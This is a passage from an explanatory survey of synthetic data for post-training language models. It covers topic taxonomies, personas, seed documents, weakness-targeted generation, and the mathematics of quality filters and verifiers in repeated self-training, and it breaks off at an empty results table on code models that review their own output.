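The researchers also tried deliberately bad data, sampled from Qwen3-30B-Instruct at temperature 2.0 without discarding unlikely tokens. About 62% of the outputs contained no usable code. Training on this text still raised pass@1 to 48.1% and pass@5 to 64.0%, so the gain cannot have come mainly from correct solutions.

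The explanation seems incomplete for this experiment. A model that learned the high-temperature text perfectly would behave like the original model at a higher temperature, and changing the original model's temperature had brought little improvement. The gain may therefore depend on the model learning the text only partly.

These results show that training a model on its own unchecked output need not make it worse. They do not conflict with Nakamura and colleagues' finding that OLMo 2 declined when trained on its own free-running text, because Zhang and colleagues supplied the programming problems and used only one round. Repeating the process could make the output less varied, especially if each round discards unlikely tokens.

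## Taxonomies and topic seeds

In most of the experiments with checked answers, people had supplied the problems. When a model also writes the problems, the subjects it defaults to can make up most of the dataset, however well a verifier checks the answers. Developers can counter this by deciding what the data should cover before generation starts. They draw up a list of topics or a taxonomy, which is a tree of subjects whose leaves each receive their own examples, and put one entry at a time into the generator's prompt. Any material that steers a prompt in this way is a seed, including a persona, a document or an example task.

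Suppose a generator asked for "a tax question" writes about cross-border work once in 100,000 attempts, close to the rate in the earlier example of typicality bias. A batch of 100,000 questions then contains one about cross-border work on average, and has a 37% chance of containing none. If the developer instead divides taxation into 1,000 leaf topics, one of them cross-border work, and requests 100 questions for each, a batch of the same size contains 100 questions about cross-border work. Without the taxonomy, it would take an average of 10 million questions to produce that many.

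If N examples are split evenly across the V leaves of a taxonomy, each leaf gets N/V examples. Sampling without the taxonomy gives a topic N × p examples, where p is the rate at which the generator produces that topic by default. The taxonomy therefore yields more examples for topics with p below 1/V and fewer for topics with p above 1/V. It does not improve coverage of topics it leaves out.

### LAB

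Sudalairaj, Bhandwaldar and colleagues at IBM and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab (2024) designed the method in *LAB* to address a weakness in Self-Instruct, which draws each prompt's example tasks at random from its whole pool. They argue that such a mixture does not focus on any particular task, so the generator falls back on its most common kinds of output. Each LAB prompt therefore contains examples from only one leaf of the taxonomy.

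People build the tree, which has three main branches: knowledge, foundational skills and compositional skills. The knowledge branch divides documents first by type, such as textbooks, and then by field, such as finance. Foundational skills are mathematics, coding, language and reasoning, and their examples come from existing public datasets. Compositional skills combine knowledge and foundational skills, as in writing an email to staff about the company's quarterly results. To add a task, someone creates a leaf and attaches one to three examples.

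For each compositional skills leaf, the generator, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, writes questions, discards unsuitable ones, answers the rest, and rates each question-answer pair on a three-point scale. For knowledge leaves, it also receives documents on the subject and checks that its answers agree with them. It could therefore answer questions about this year's tax thresholds correctly even if the thresholds changed after its pretraining.

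Sudalairaj and colleagues generated 1.2 million examples, about half for knowledge and half for skills. Mistral 7B trained on these examples scored 7.66 out of 10 on MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversations. Zephyr-7B-beta, the best-scoring rival built on the same base model, scored 7.34. Llama 2 13B trained on the same examples scored 7.23, against 7.20 for WizardLM-13B, but it solved only 40.1% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, against 48.2% for Orca-2. All three rivals were trained with GPT-4 as the teacher, a much stronger model than Mixtral.

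No experiment tested the same procedure without the tree, so other parts of the method could explain these scores. LAB also trained on knowledge before skills and used very large batches. A follow-up paper, *Unveiling the Secret Recipe* (Pareja, Nayak and colleagues, 2024), found no significant difference between training in phases and training on all the data at once. But larger batches with lower learning rates improved results, so some of LAB's lead may come from its training settings.

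### GLAN

Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data (Almost) from Scratch*, had GPT-4 write nearly the whole tree, using the education system as a model. Their method, called GLAN, has five steps:

1. GPT-4 lists fields of knowledge and work and divides them into disciplines. Human annotators vote on which to keep, and 126 remained.
2. GPT-4 lists the subjects that a student of each discipline should learn. Ten requests per discipline gave 100 to 200 subjects on average.
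3. For each subject, GPT-4 writes a syllabus of 10 to 30 class sessions with about five key concepts each.
4. The program picks one or two sessions and up to five of their concepts, and GPT-4 writes a homework question that uses them.
5. GPT-3.5 answers the question.

Recombining concepts yields many different prompts. A session with five concepts offers 31 selections, and two such sessions offer 575 selections that use concepts from both. A syllabus of 20 sessions therefore allows about 110,000 prompts. The researchers generated 10 million questions with answers, only about 530 per subject if each discipline has 150 subjects.

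The table compares Mistral 7B before and after training on these data. The last four rows give results on parts of MMLU, a set of exam questions.

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 43.4 | 80.8 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 10.0 | 32.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 53.9 | 81.1 |
| Science and technology | 52.0 | 60.1 |
| Humanities | 56.5 | 54.9 |
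| Social sciences | 73.3 | 71.8 |
| Other subjects | 70.1 | 68.6 |

The tree covered the humanities and social sciences, yet scores in both fell slightly. Li and colleagues suggest that the model learned from GPT-3.5 to reason step by step, which helps with calculations but can add errors when a question mostly requires recalling a fact. The trained model was also comparatively weak in American history, divinity and radiology. Including a discipline in the tree gives the model practice in it, but homework questions and answers may not teach many of the facts needed for an exam.

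### Topic lists and tags

NVIDIA used a simpler structure for Nemotron-4 340B (2024). The generator listed broad topics and then subtopics for each, and people added others. The generator then wrote questions and other tasks from the combined list of about 3,000 entries. Mathematics and Python programming had separate keyword lists. A list like this is quick to make and easy to extend, but each entry is broad, so the generator still determines much of what a question is about.

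Developers can check what their existing instructions cover before adding more. To build the Infinity Instruct Subject dataset, Du, Zhao and colleagues collected about 7 million existing instructions and had a model tag each with the knowledge and skills it requires (*Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets*, 2025). After they merged tags with the same meaning, 21,378 remained.

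They then chose about 1.2 million instructions as seeds. These included instructions with a tag that occurred fewer than 200 times, those with more than four tags, and those that a base model predicted especially badly. A strong model rewrote the seeds into harder or more varied instructions. Finally, they compared a fine-tuned model's answers with reference answers and generated further questions about whatever it got wrong. The result was 1.47 million new instructions.

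This method starts from real gaps in existing data, but it cannot target the rarest topics. Du and colleagues deleted any tag with fewer than 100 occurrences as noise, which in a pool of 7 million removes tags rarer than about 1 in 70,000. An instruction about such a topic can still become a seed for another reason, but not because the topic is rare.

### How much the tree itself contributes

Du and colleagues separated coverage from the amount of data by drawing several sets of 20,000 instructions from their own dataset. They placed the instructions on a two-dimensional map by meaning and counted how many cells of a grid each set occupied. Models trained on sets that occupied more cells scored higher, and so did models trained on more difficult sets. At this size, performance seemed to depend more on coverage than on difficulty. But the researchers selected the sets for these properties,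 so other differences between the instructions may have contributed.

*DS2-INSTRUCT* (Xu, Samia and Liu, 2026) includes a more direct test, which removes parts of the method. The system needs only a description of the task. A model lists 50 keywords, then repeatedly adds prerequisite concepts and specialized ones that build on them. It also extracts keywords from passages of Wikipedia, court documents, scientific papers and other sources. The system combines each keyword with six kinds of question, which ask the reader to remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate or create. Not counting those extracted from passages, the process can produce 1,050 keywords, which give 6,300 combinations. Pairs of keywords provide many more.

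The researchers trained three base models on 6,000 examples for each of seven tests in finance, medicine, science, logic and mathematics. The table gives average scores in percent. Among the other generation methods, InstructMix, which combines skills extracted by a model, scored highest for all three base models.

| Base model | Before training | Self-Instruct | InstructMix | DS2-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
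| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 51.7 | 53.1 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 23.7 | 25.9 | 42.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.7 | 20.3 | 30.3 | 37.8 |

Much of the large gains for Llama and Mistral probably came from learning the answer format. Before training, Llama scored 9.8% on a four-option logic test where random guessing would score 25%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Qwen's 1.9-point lead over InstructMix is a better guide to the value of coverage. In experiments with Mistral on four of the tests, removing either the keyword expansion or the six kinds of question lowered accuracy.

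Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*, tested the effect of tree depth separately. Their system, Simula, first splits a dataset's description into factors. For stories about cats, these might be the type of cat, the story format and the audience. Simula then builds a tree for each factor and combines nodes from different trees. The simplest version used only the top level of each tree, and a second used all levels. A third used the top level but varied the prompts by turning each combination into several more specific requests and making half of them harder.

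Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote up to 512,000 examples for each test, and Gemma 3 4B trained on them. A deeper tree alone did no better than the simplest version on law exams and slightly worse on GSM8K as the data grew. On one cybersecurity test, varied prompts alone stopped helping early, and on another they gave weak results when there were few examples. Using a deeper tree and varied prompts together improved accuracy on every test at every data size.

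This is the best evidence that a detailed tree improves training data, but it also shows that detail alone is not enough. The full system, which adds quality checks, requires up to five times as many model calls per example as the simplest version. Davidson and colleagues consider the extra calls worthwhile because training usually costs more than generation.

Fine divisions also help find a model's mistakes. *NodeSyn* (2026) measured how often models failed on test prompts written from a tree. Adding a third level to the tree raised the failure rate from 24.9% to 29.8% for medical advice and from 13.8% to 16.5% for self-harm. The prompts were for testing rather than training, but the results suggest that the lower levels reach cases that models handle less well.

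### Personas and attributes

A prompt can describe the person asking instead of naming a topic. Persona Hub (Ge et al., 2024) is a collection of a billion model-written personas, which are short descriptions such as "a PR manager with insights into public relations strategy". A developer can ask the model for a nurse's tax question in one call and a fisherman's in the next.

In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) tested whether this increases variety. They found that model-written instructions that used Persona Hub repeated words and phrases more than two sets of human-written instructions did, on nearly every measure. They then had models respond to 100 creative writing requests without a persona, with a detailed persona, or with only the first few words of that persona ("a PR manager").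 In the table, higher scores mean sequences of words repeat less often. Human responses to the same requests scored 3.03.

| Model | Length limit | No persona | Short persona | Detailed persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 3.15 | 3.23 | 3.26 |
| | Yes | 3.32 | 3.37 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 2.87 | 2.85 | 2.84 |
| | Yes | 3.08 | 3.09 | 3.08 |

Personas slightly improved DeepSeek-V3's score and left Llama's about the same. Adding detail to the personas made almost no difference, and asking both models to keep their responses to human length helped more than any persona. However, Kambhatla and colleagues mainly measured wording, and personas may affect subject matter more. In *DALDALL* (2026), which generated legal search queries, increasing the number of personas from three to ten made the queries more varied in meaning but less varied in wording.

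Other results are more favourable to personas. Removing them made the instructions in *PIKA* (2025) easier and more repetitive. In *DeepPersona* (2025), human raters compared responses by how varied their suggestions were. Responses that used the paper's long, detailed personas won 60 of 69 comparisons, while those that used Persona Hub's short ones won 9 of 65. The raters were judging personal advice, where details about the user lead to different suggestions, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Kambhatla and colleagues' finding about detail.

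A persona can also shorten replies. In *PersonaFactory* (2026), adding the user's persona to the prompt cut the median reply length by about half. *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety* (2026) points out that a longer prompt may itself alter the output. It also remains uncertain whether a request written for a persona still means what the developer intended. For example, a tax question rewritten for a fisherman may mention a boat but omit the pension rule it was supposed to test.

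A large collection of personas does not guarantee coverage. PIKA's personas, for example, came mostly from broad fields rather than narrow specialties. *Persona Generators* (2026) addresses this by choosing personas to cover the range of possible traits and opinions, instead of trying to make each one resemble a real individual.

Attributes give the developer more direct control. Twenty countries, ten kinds of income and five family situations make 1,000 combinations, and a program can go through them all. Some combinations may be impossible or make no sense, such as a horror novel for toddlers, so Simula has the model plan which attributes belong together.

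### Source documents

Unlike a topic name, a document gives the generator facts as well as a subject. If the prompt includes a page of guidance on cross-border pensions, the generator can write a question about a rule it would not otherwise have covered and take the answer from the text. LAB used documents in its knowledge branch for this purpose.

*From Real to Synthetic* (2025) generates each instruction from three seeds: a web document, a likely user and that user's reason for asking. For comparison, the researchers also generated 100,000 instructions from example instructions alone. Training on these improved the model much less than training on the same number generated from the three seeds. Choosing examples with related meanings instead of random ones made little difference. Because the comparison removed all three seeds together, it is unknown how much of the benefit came from the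 documents.

Documents also cover topics unevenly. Tax authorities may publish many pages about filing online and none about an unusual dispute between two countries. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their keyword sources favour well-documented topics over new or specialized ones.

### Harder rewrites and no seed at all

Evol-Instruct, the 2023 method behind the WizardLM models, has a model rewrite existing instructions to make them more demanding. It might turn "How much tax is due on a salary of 40,000?" into a question about someone who earned the salary in two countries and moved halfway through the year. Repeated rewriting can produce very difficult questions, but Li and colleagues object that the range of subjects still depends on the original instructions.

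Magpie (2024) uses no seed. A chat model normally receives a marker that opens the user's turn, followed by the user's message. Magpie supplies only the marker, so the model writes a plausible user message itself. A second call produces the answer. The questions therefore reflect the kinds of request the model learned in training, and rare topics again appear only by chance.

Du and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on data from several of these methods and reported scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model judge compares answers with those of GPT-4.

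| Training data | Examples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 100,000 | 7.2 |
| Evol-Instruct | 143,000 | 8.5 |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 652,000 | 14.6 |
| Magpie | 300,000 | 22.7 |
| Infinity Instruct Subject | 1.46 million | 36.2 |

The ranking does not show which seeds work best, because different models wrote the answers and the datasets differ in size. Size alone does not explain the scores, since GenQA has 6.5 million instructions and scored only 9.1. On a measure of how evenly instructions spread over the map of meanings, Magpie scored 4.98, close to the 5.02 of Infinity Instruct Subject, while Alpaca scored 4.37 and real conversations scored 4.65. Magpie's score shows that a model can produce quite varied requests without a seed. The lower score for real conversations reflects that people ask some things much more often than others, so the most even dataset is not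 the one that best matches real use.

### Seeding from measured weaknesses

A developer can also choose topics by testing what the model gets wrong. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, after noticing that training on generated data affected skills unevenly. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on accumulated synthetic mathematics problems, it improved at several skills that were already strong, including handling data and money, but got worse at some weak ones, including algebra and scheduling. The researchers call this a polarization of competence.

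A model tagged each problem with the skills it requires. The probability that the tested model had mastered each skill was then calculated, assuming that a model with all the required skills answers correctly 90% of the time and a model without them 10% of the time.

This calculation can exaggerate small changes. For problems that require only one skill, each correct answer multiplies the odds of mastery by nine, and each wrong answer divides them by nine. Starting from even odds, 11 correct answers out of 20 give a 98.8% probability of mastery, while 9 give 1.2%. A modest fall in accuracy can therefore look like the loss of a whole skill. Luo and colleagues describe the scores as a heuristic, and they did not measure the skills again after applying their remedy. The uneven effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

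The remedy, called KITE, runs for five rounds. Each round retrains the original model on the human data and all the data generated so far. To produce new data, KITE finds the weak skills and has the current model write 2,000 questions that target them. It selects 500 of these, and gpt-5-mini supplies the final answers.

While the model writes the questions, KITE raises the chance of less likely tokens. It multiplies each token's probability by r^0.75, where r is the token's rank, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% end up at about 84%, 14% and 2%. A token ranked 1,000th is multiplied by 178 before rescaling, so the method can also introduce words that do not fit.

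To select questions, KITE has the current model answer each one ten times. It then measures how much the answers differ in meaning, giving more weight to answers that the model assigns a higher probability. The score is zero if all ten answers mean the same thing, and ln 2 if they divide evenly into two unrelated groups. KITE leaves out the fifth of questions with the lowest scores and the fifth with the highest, which are probably too easy and too hard for the model, respectively. But questions that the model always answers wrongly in the same way also score low, so KITE tends to leave them out too.

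The table shows average percent accuracy on four math and science tests after five rounds. All synthetic methods kept the human data and added 500 questions per round.

| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 43.45 | 71.10 |
| Human data only | 44.55 | 71.92 |
| With Self-Instruct | 43.90 | 71.45 |
| With questions on weak skills, no selection | 44.57 | 71.79 |
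| With KITE | 45.23 | 72.86 |

Keeping human data had prevented a collapse, but adding Self-Instruct questions to it gave worse results than the human data alone, in these two models and in the three others tested. KITE had the highest average in all five models, by 0.6 to 0.9 points over the next best method. Its gains were clearest on GSM8K, while those on the hardest science test could have been due to chance.

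Without weakness profiles, KITE's average for the Llama model dropped to 43.2, slightly below the initial model. Without the rank adjustment, it was 44.9, so choosing the right skills mattered much more than making the wording less predictable. In *TableDreamer* (2025), which generated questions about tables, training without selecting questions by weakness also lowered performance, by 4.4 points, even though it used more data.

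In KITE, gpt-5-mini was instructed to rewrite correct answers and replace wrong ones, so the trained models learned from a stronger teacher and the method is not purely self-training. The other synthetic methods used gpt-5-mini in the same way, so the comparison among the synthetic methods is fair. The comparison with human data is less even, because the model trained on human data received no answers from gpt-5-mini and had 2,500 fewer examples.

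### Gaps in a model-written tree

A model that rarely writes about a topic may also leave it out when it generates a topic tree. These omissions compound across levels. If each level includes 90% of the branches it should, a four-level tree reaches only about 66% of the leaves.

Davidson and colleagues compared taxonomies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash with six written by experts. With a single prompt per node, the model included about half of the experts' categories. Simula prompts the model for several sets of suggestions and has it criticize and revise them, which raised the share to 74% for factual taxonomies, such as those of species, and 78% for conceptual ones, such as types of harm. The model also added many sensible categories that the experts' conceptual taxonomies lacked, so a taxonomy can be much larger than an expert's and still miss about a fifth of its categories.

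Topic trees written by a model are a poor test of their own coverage. Davidson and colleagues found that real datasets nearly always covered less of Simula's trees than its generated data did, and concluded that the real data lacked large parts of the subject. But the generated data came from those same trees, and a real question on a topic missing from the tree would be assigned to the most similar node.

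A developer can look for gaps in the tree by sorting real questions into it and allowing the answer "none of these". A sample of 3,000 questions has a 95% chance of including at least one on a topic that makes up 1 in 1,000 questions. For rarer topics, asking a specialist would be more efficient, because the specialist can add a missing leaf without waiting for a user to ask about it.

### Repetition within leaves

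A generator asked for 100 questions on a taxonomy leaf such as cross-border work will repeat some problems. If 90% of its questions are about a commuter with one employer, only about ten cover anything else. Increasing the request to 1,000 adds about 810 more questions about such commuters and 90 about other cases. LAB's leaves are at risk of this repetition because every prompt for a leaf draws on the same one to three examples.

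Splitting a leaf further helps if the new leaves describe different situations, such as remote work, two employers or retirement abroad. GLAN varies its combinations of concepts for the same purpose. Simula generates several requests for a leaf at once and keeps some of them. As in verbalized sampling, the model has its other suggestions in context. When a leaf needs very many examples, Simula generates them one after another, with the earlier attempts in the prompt.

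### Equal weights and real use

Giving every leaf the same number of examples can make the data differ from the target distribution. If one in five real tax questions is about ordinary salaries, a leaf for that topic should get 20,000 of 100,000 examples, but it gets only 100 if they are split equally among 1,000 leaves. Cross-border cases may be so overrepresented that the trained assistant starts asking every user where they live.

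How a taxonomy divides subjects also affects how much of the data each one gets, even though nobody chose those proportions. GLAN's 126 disciplines include four in the formal sciences, such as mathematics, and three in agriculture. If every discipline got the same number of examples, agriculture would get three quarters as many as the formal sciences.

A compromise is to divide half the budget equally among the leaves and the other half in proportion to real use. In the tax example, each leaf gets 50 examples from the equal half. Ordinary salaries get another 10,000, for a total of 10,050, while a topic that accounts for 1 in 100,000 questions still has 50. Prompts from real users can provide the second half, as long as they are recent and come from the people the assistant will serve.

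### Weak knowledge at rare leaves

The generator is often least accurate on the taxonomy's rare topics. If 57% of its answers about cross-border pensions are correct, a leaf with 100 examples on that topic adds about 43 wrong answers to the training data. Free sampling would have produced about one question on the topic, so in this case the taxonomy increases both coverage and the number of errors.

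The 57% is the accuracy of Simula's teacher model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on exams in Swiss, EU and international law. Simula's own checks rejected 61% of the examples it generated for this test, compared with 2 to 9% for most others. On GSM8K, where the teacher scored 88%, training on the most complex 40% of the data gave 10% higher accuracy than training on the least complex 40%. But on the law exams, adding more data improved accuracy only when the data was the least complex.

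Before filling a rare leaf, a developer can test the generator on a few questions with known answers. If the generator does badly, the developer needs source documents, a stronger generator or answers from a specialist for that leaf.

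## Quality filters and verifiers

A generator that gets 43 of 100 answers about cross-border pensions wrong still gets 57 right, so a developer can try to discard the wrong answers and keep the right ones. The filter rarely separates the two perfectly. It also changes which kinds of right answers remain in the data, and over many rounds its errors and biases can shape the model more than the original data do.

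### Filtering as reweighting

Let p(y | x) be the probability that the generator gives answer y to question x, and r(x, y) the chance that the filter accepts this answer. The accepted answers then follow the distribution

q(y | x) = p(y | x) × r(x, y) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the share of all answers to x that the filter accepts. Answers with an above-average chance of acceptance become more common, and the others become rarer. For a perfect filter, r is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, and the formula reduces to the earlier one for sharpening.

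Suppose 60% of the generator's answers are right and the filter accepts 90% of those. If it also accepts 20% of the wrong answers, right answers make up 0.54/(0.54 + 0.08), or 87%, of the kept data. If it accepts 80% of the wrong answers, right answers make up only 63%, barely more than the 60% without a filter.

The calculation is simpler in odds. The generator produces 1.5 right answers for every wrong one, and the filter multiplies these odds by its acceptance rate for right answers divided by its acceptance rate for wrong ones. This ratio is 4.5 in the first case and 1.125 in the second. A stricter filter that accepts 45% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones also has a ratio of 4.5, so 87% of the answers it accepts are still right, but the developer must generate twice as many candidates to end up with the same number of accepted answers. Adding a second filter with a ratio of 4.5 would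 raise the share of right answers to 97% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but would not improve it if both filters accepted the same wrong answers.

A filter that accepts answers at random has the same r for all of them, so q equals p and the filter only shrinks the dataset. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used such a filter as a control in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*. In each of ten rounds, a model wrote 50,000 continuations of short openings. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of Llama 2 7B on all the texts, on a random 70%, or on the best 70%. Llama 2 13B chose the best texts by testing whether it could answer questions from a passage, whether the passage was consistent, and whether a summary preserved its meaning.

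| Measure | Start | No filter, round 10 | Random 70%, round 10 | Best 70%, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match between meaning and sentence structure | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy at translating new sentences into logic (%) | 34 | 21 | 23 | 41 |
| Variety of sentence constructions (bits) | – | 3.14 | 3.21 | 4.28 |
| Regularity of verb forms | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

The random filter gave almost the same results as no filter, so the benefit came from which texts the quality filter kept, not from the smaller dataset. The quality filter also preserved more variety than training on everything, but it did not stop all drift. Irregular verb forms such as "wrung" became 15% rarer with the quality filter and 43% rarer without one. The experiment used ordinary text rather than instructions and answers, so the size of these effects may differ in post-training.

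### What each kind of check can detect

Developers use several kinds of verifier, which differ in the mistakes they can find and in cost.

| Check | What it can detect | What it lets through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Repetition, wrong length, missing fields, code that does not compile | Well-formed wrong answers | Almost none per answer |
| Execution tests | Wrong results on the cases tested | Errors outside those cases | Writing the tests and running the programs |
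| Reward model, trained on human preferences | Answers of a kind that raters disliked | Fluent mistakes that raters also missed | Collecting ratings, then scoring each answer |
| Model judge, prompted with criteria | Unclear reasoning, conflicts with a source in the prompt | Mistakes that the judge would also make | One or more model calls per answer |
| Self-scoring by the generator | Answers to which it gives a low probability or rating | Mistakes to which it gives a high one | Extra candidates and scoring, but no second model |

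For the tax assistant, a rule can reject an answer that contains no amount, and a program can recalculate the tax due on a given income. Neither can check whether the assistant should have recommended an accountant. An LLM judge might be able to, particularly if its prompt includes the relevant guidance. Running the rule and the program first reduces the number of answers that need the judge, which takes more compute.

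### When an imperfect verifier is good enough

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how accurate a filter must be in a simple case with two possible answers. Let e be the generator's error rate, φ the share of right answers that the filter accepts, and ψ the share of wrong ones. With unlimited data, a classifier trained on the accepted answers becomes perfect if

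e < 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

This condition holds when accepted right answers, (1 − e)φ, outnumber accepted wrong ones, eψ. Without a filter, the generator's error rate must stay below 50%. A filter that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones raises that limit to 82%. If the filter still accepts 90% of right answers but also accepts 80% of wrong ones, the limit is 53%. Above the limit, the classifier learns the opposite of the right answers.

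The sudden switch from perfect to completely wrong predictions occurs only with unlimited data. In simulations with limited data, accuracy changed more gradually. With one weak filter, training on about 10,000 examples worked better than training on more, probably because extra data reduced random error but not the error the filter let through.

A filter for a language model can also meet the condition on average but fail it on particular questions. If the generator always gives the same wrong filing deadline and the judge accepts it, every answer in the training data about that deadline will be wrong.

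Feng and colleagues tested filters on a transformer trained to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. The model's first choice was within 1% of the right answer for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was right for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate it rated most probable was right for only 19.2%. The model's own probabilities therefore failed to identify many of the right answers it produced.

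New transformers trained on 10 million unfiltered answers from a generator did worse than the generator itself, which had learned from 200,000 correct examples. A perfect filter nearly doubled accuracy. When the filter accepted every right answer and some wrong ones, the new models began to beat the generator once it accepted no more than about 54% of the wrong answers. This corresponds to 1/(1 + ψ/φ) of about 0.65, where φ is the share of right answers accepted and ψ the share of wrong ones.

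Feng and colleagues see this as agreement with their theory. But the generator's error rate was about 80%, and at that rate the theory would have required a much better filter. At the observed turning point, about two thirds of the accepted answers were still wrong. Right answers may not have to be the majority when the wrong ones differ, as in the earlier example with ten different wrong filing dates. Some answers that missed the 1% limit may also have been close enough to be useful.

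A second experiment showed that a better writer is not always a better filter. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on an eighth of a news dataset and had it write summaries for all the articles. They then compared three ways of selecting summaries for training:

- Selecting the summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones worked best. The top eighth gave a better model than all the human summaries did.
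- Selecting those with the lowest perplexity according to Llama 2 itself also gave a better model than the generator.
- Selecting those with the lowest perplexity according to a fine-tuned Llama 3, which wrote better summaries than Llama 2, worked about as well as random selection.

The first method used human summaries of articles that the generator had not trained on, so it added information as well as removing mistakes. Feng and colleagues think Llama 2's own selection helped because it favoured easily learned examples from a larger set of articles. They suggest estimating φ and ψ before choosing a verifier. A developer could do this by labelling a few hundred answers by hand, which costs much less than training a model on each filter's output.

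### Where repeated filtering leads

A filter that helps in one round may stop helping if the developer uses it in every round. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this with linear regression in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. Their verifier has its own estimate, θ_c, of the true weights, and accepts an example if its y value is close enough to the value θ_c predicts.

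A single round of filtering removes many answers that are far off, which reduces random error. It also moves the model's estimate towards θ_c, which may be wrong. The model improves if the first effect is larger. Over many rounds, the second effect takes over. For the estimate θ_k after k rounds,

average of ‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) × average of ‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + sampling error,

where ρ is between 0 and 1. If the number of accepted examples per round grows without limit, the sampling error vanishes and the model converges on θ_c, wherever it started. A stricter verifier speeds this up but does not change the end point.

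Suppose the tax assistant's answers should average 100 words. They start at an average of 80, the verifier scores 110-word answers highest, and each round halves the gap to 110. The average becomes 95 after one round, 102.5 after two, about 106 after three and about 108 after four. The error falls from 20 words to 2.5 in the first two rounds, then rises towards 10. A developer who looked only at those two rounds would expect further improvement.

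Yi and colleagues tested their theory on an image generator initially trained on only 500 images of handwritten digits. In each round, a verifier selected the most realistic tenth of the generated images for each digit. After 40 rounds with a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the generator's error score fell to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000. Without a filter, the images deteriorated badly. With verifiers trained on fewer images, the generator stopped improving early or got worse, as expected if the improvement comes from information the verifier provides.

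They also trained a 135-million-parameter language model to summarize news for 15 rounds, keeping the one-eighth of its summaries that best matched human ones. The scores rose and then levelled off, while the scores of a chain trained without filtering fluctuated around the starting point. The gains did not reverse, but this verifier had access to the human summaries and so was unlikely to have much bias.

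*Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that language models trained on mathematics, with a reward model as the filter, improved at first and then got worse when each round used the same amount of data. They improved more smoothly when the amount grew each round, although some very long runs still declined. The sampling error in Yi and colleagues' formula could explain part of this difference, since it disappears only if the rounds get larger.

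### How little outside help can suffice

A verifier that makes no mistakes has no bias to pass on. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, proved that with such a verifier, even a poor outside source of answers can be enough for steady improvement. Their procedure repeats three steps:

1. The model writes k answers to each problem, and the verifier picks out a right one if there is any.
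2. An outside source, such as a person, answers the problems that the model failed. At least a share β of these answers must be right, but nobody checks which ones.
3. The next model trains on both sets of answers, together with all earlier data.

The argument comes from boosting, an older technique that builds an accurate classifier from many weak ones by concentrating on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. The outside answers have the same total weight in every round, so each one gets more weight as fewer problems remain unsolved. When a problem gets a right answer, that answer outweighs the earlier wrong ones. The next model then has a reasonable chance of producing the right answer itself, and the verifier can confirm it.

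If β is 10%, at most 35% of problems have never received a right answer after ten rounds, and fewer than 5% after 29. The formal guarantee is stricter, requiring at least 38 rounds and about 150 attempts per problem per round to reach 95% accuracy on 2,000 problems. Thirty-eight rounds are enough only if the outside answers have almost no weight in training, and a larger weight requires more.

The guarantee also assumes that the model can fit its training data perfectly and that β does not fall as the remaining problems get harder. The second assumption is doubtful if people have to answer every problem from scratch. Amin and colleagues argue that it becomes more plausible if people can correct an improving model's drafts.

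They tested the procedure with Gemma 2 2B on mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (MBPP). The outside source was the original, untrained copy of the same model. It had a fixed total number of attempts, so each unsolved problem received more attempts as the list of them got shorter. The table shows test accuracy after five rounds, except in the first two rows.

| Training | GSM8K (%) | MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|
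| None | 21.9 | 27.4 |
| Human solutions, one round | 36.9 | 25.8 |
| All of the model's answers | 15.3 | 19.4 |
| Only its right answers | 37.1 | 32.0 |
| Right answers plus outside answers to random problems | 42.0 | 33.4 |
| Right answers plus outside answers to failed problems | 44.6 | 32.8 |

Removing wrong answers turned a decline into an improvement on both benchmarks. The outside answers helped further on GSM8K, where the model reached 43.8% even when half of them were wrong. They made little difference on MBPP, possibly because it had only 374 training problems. Both tasks have a nearly exact verifier, either an answer key or tests. The theorem does not show that a little curation is enough when the verifier is unreliable.

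### Code models that review their own code

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, compared weaker verifiers in a long loop. They were concerned that AI systems increasingly write code and also review it, so that unreliable programs could enter the training data of later models. They tested four code models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote programs from a fixed set of prompts, a review rule selected 5,000 of them, and fine-tuning continued on those programs. The main experiments added no new human data. There were five review rules:

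- No review accepted everything.
- The compile check accepted programs that Python could compile.
- The form check rejected programs that were shorter than 50 tokens or too repetitive.
- The perplexity filter kept the quarter of programs that the model itself found most predictable.
- The self-rating filter kept the quarter with the largest gap between the model's log probabilities for the labels "good" and "bad".

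The next table gives the share of problems solved, in percent, on two sets of Python exercises, HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

| Model and test | Start | No review | Compile | Form | Perplexity | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
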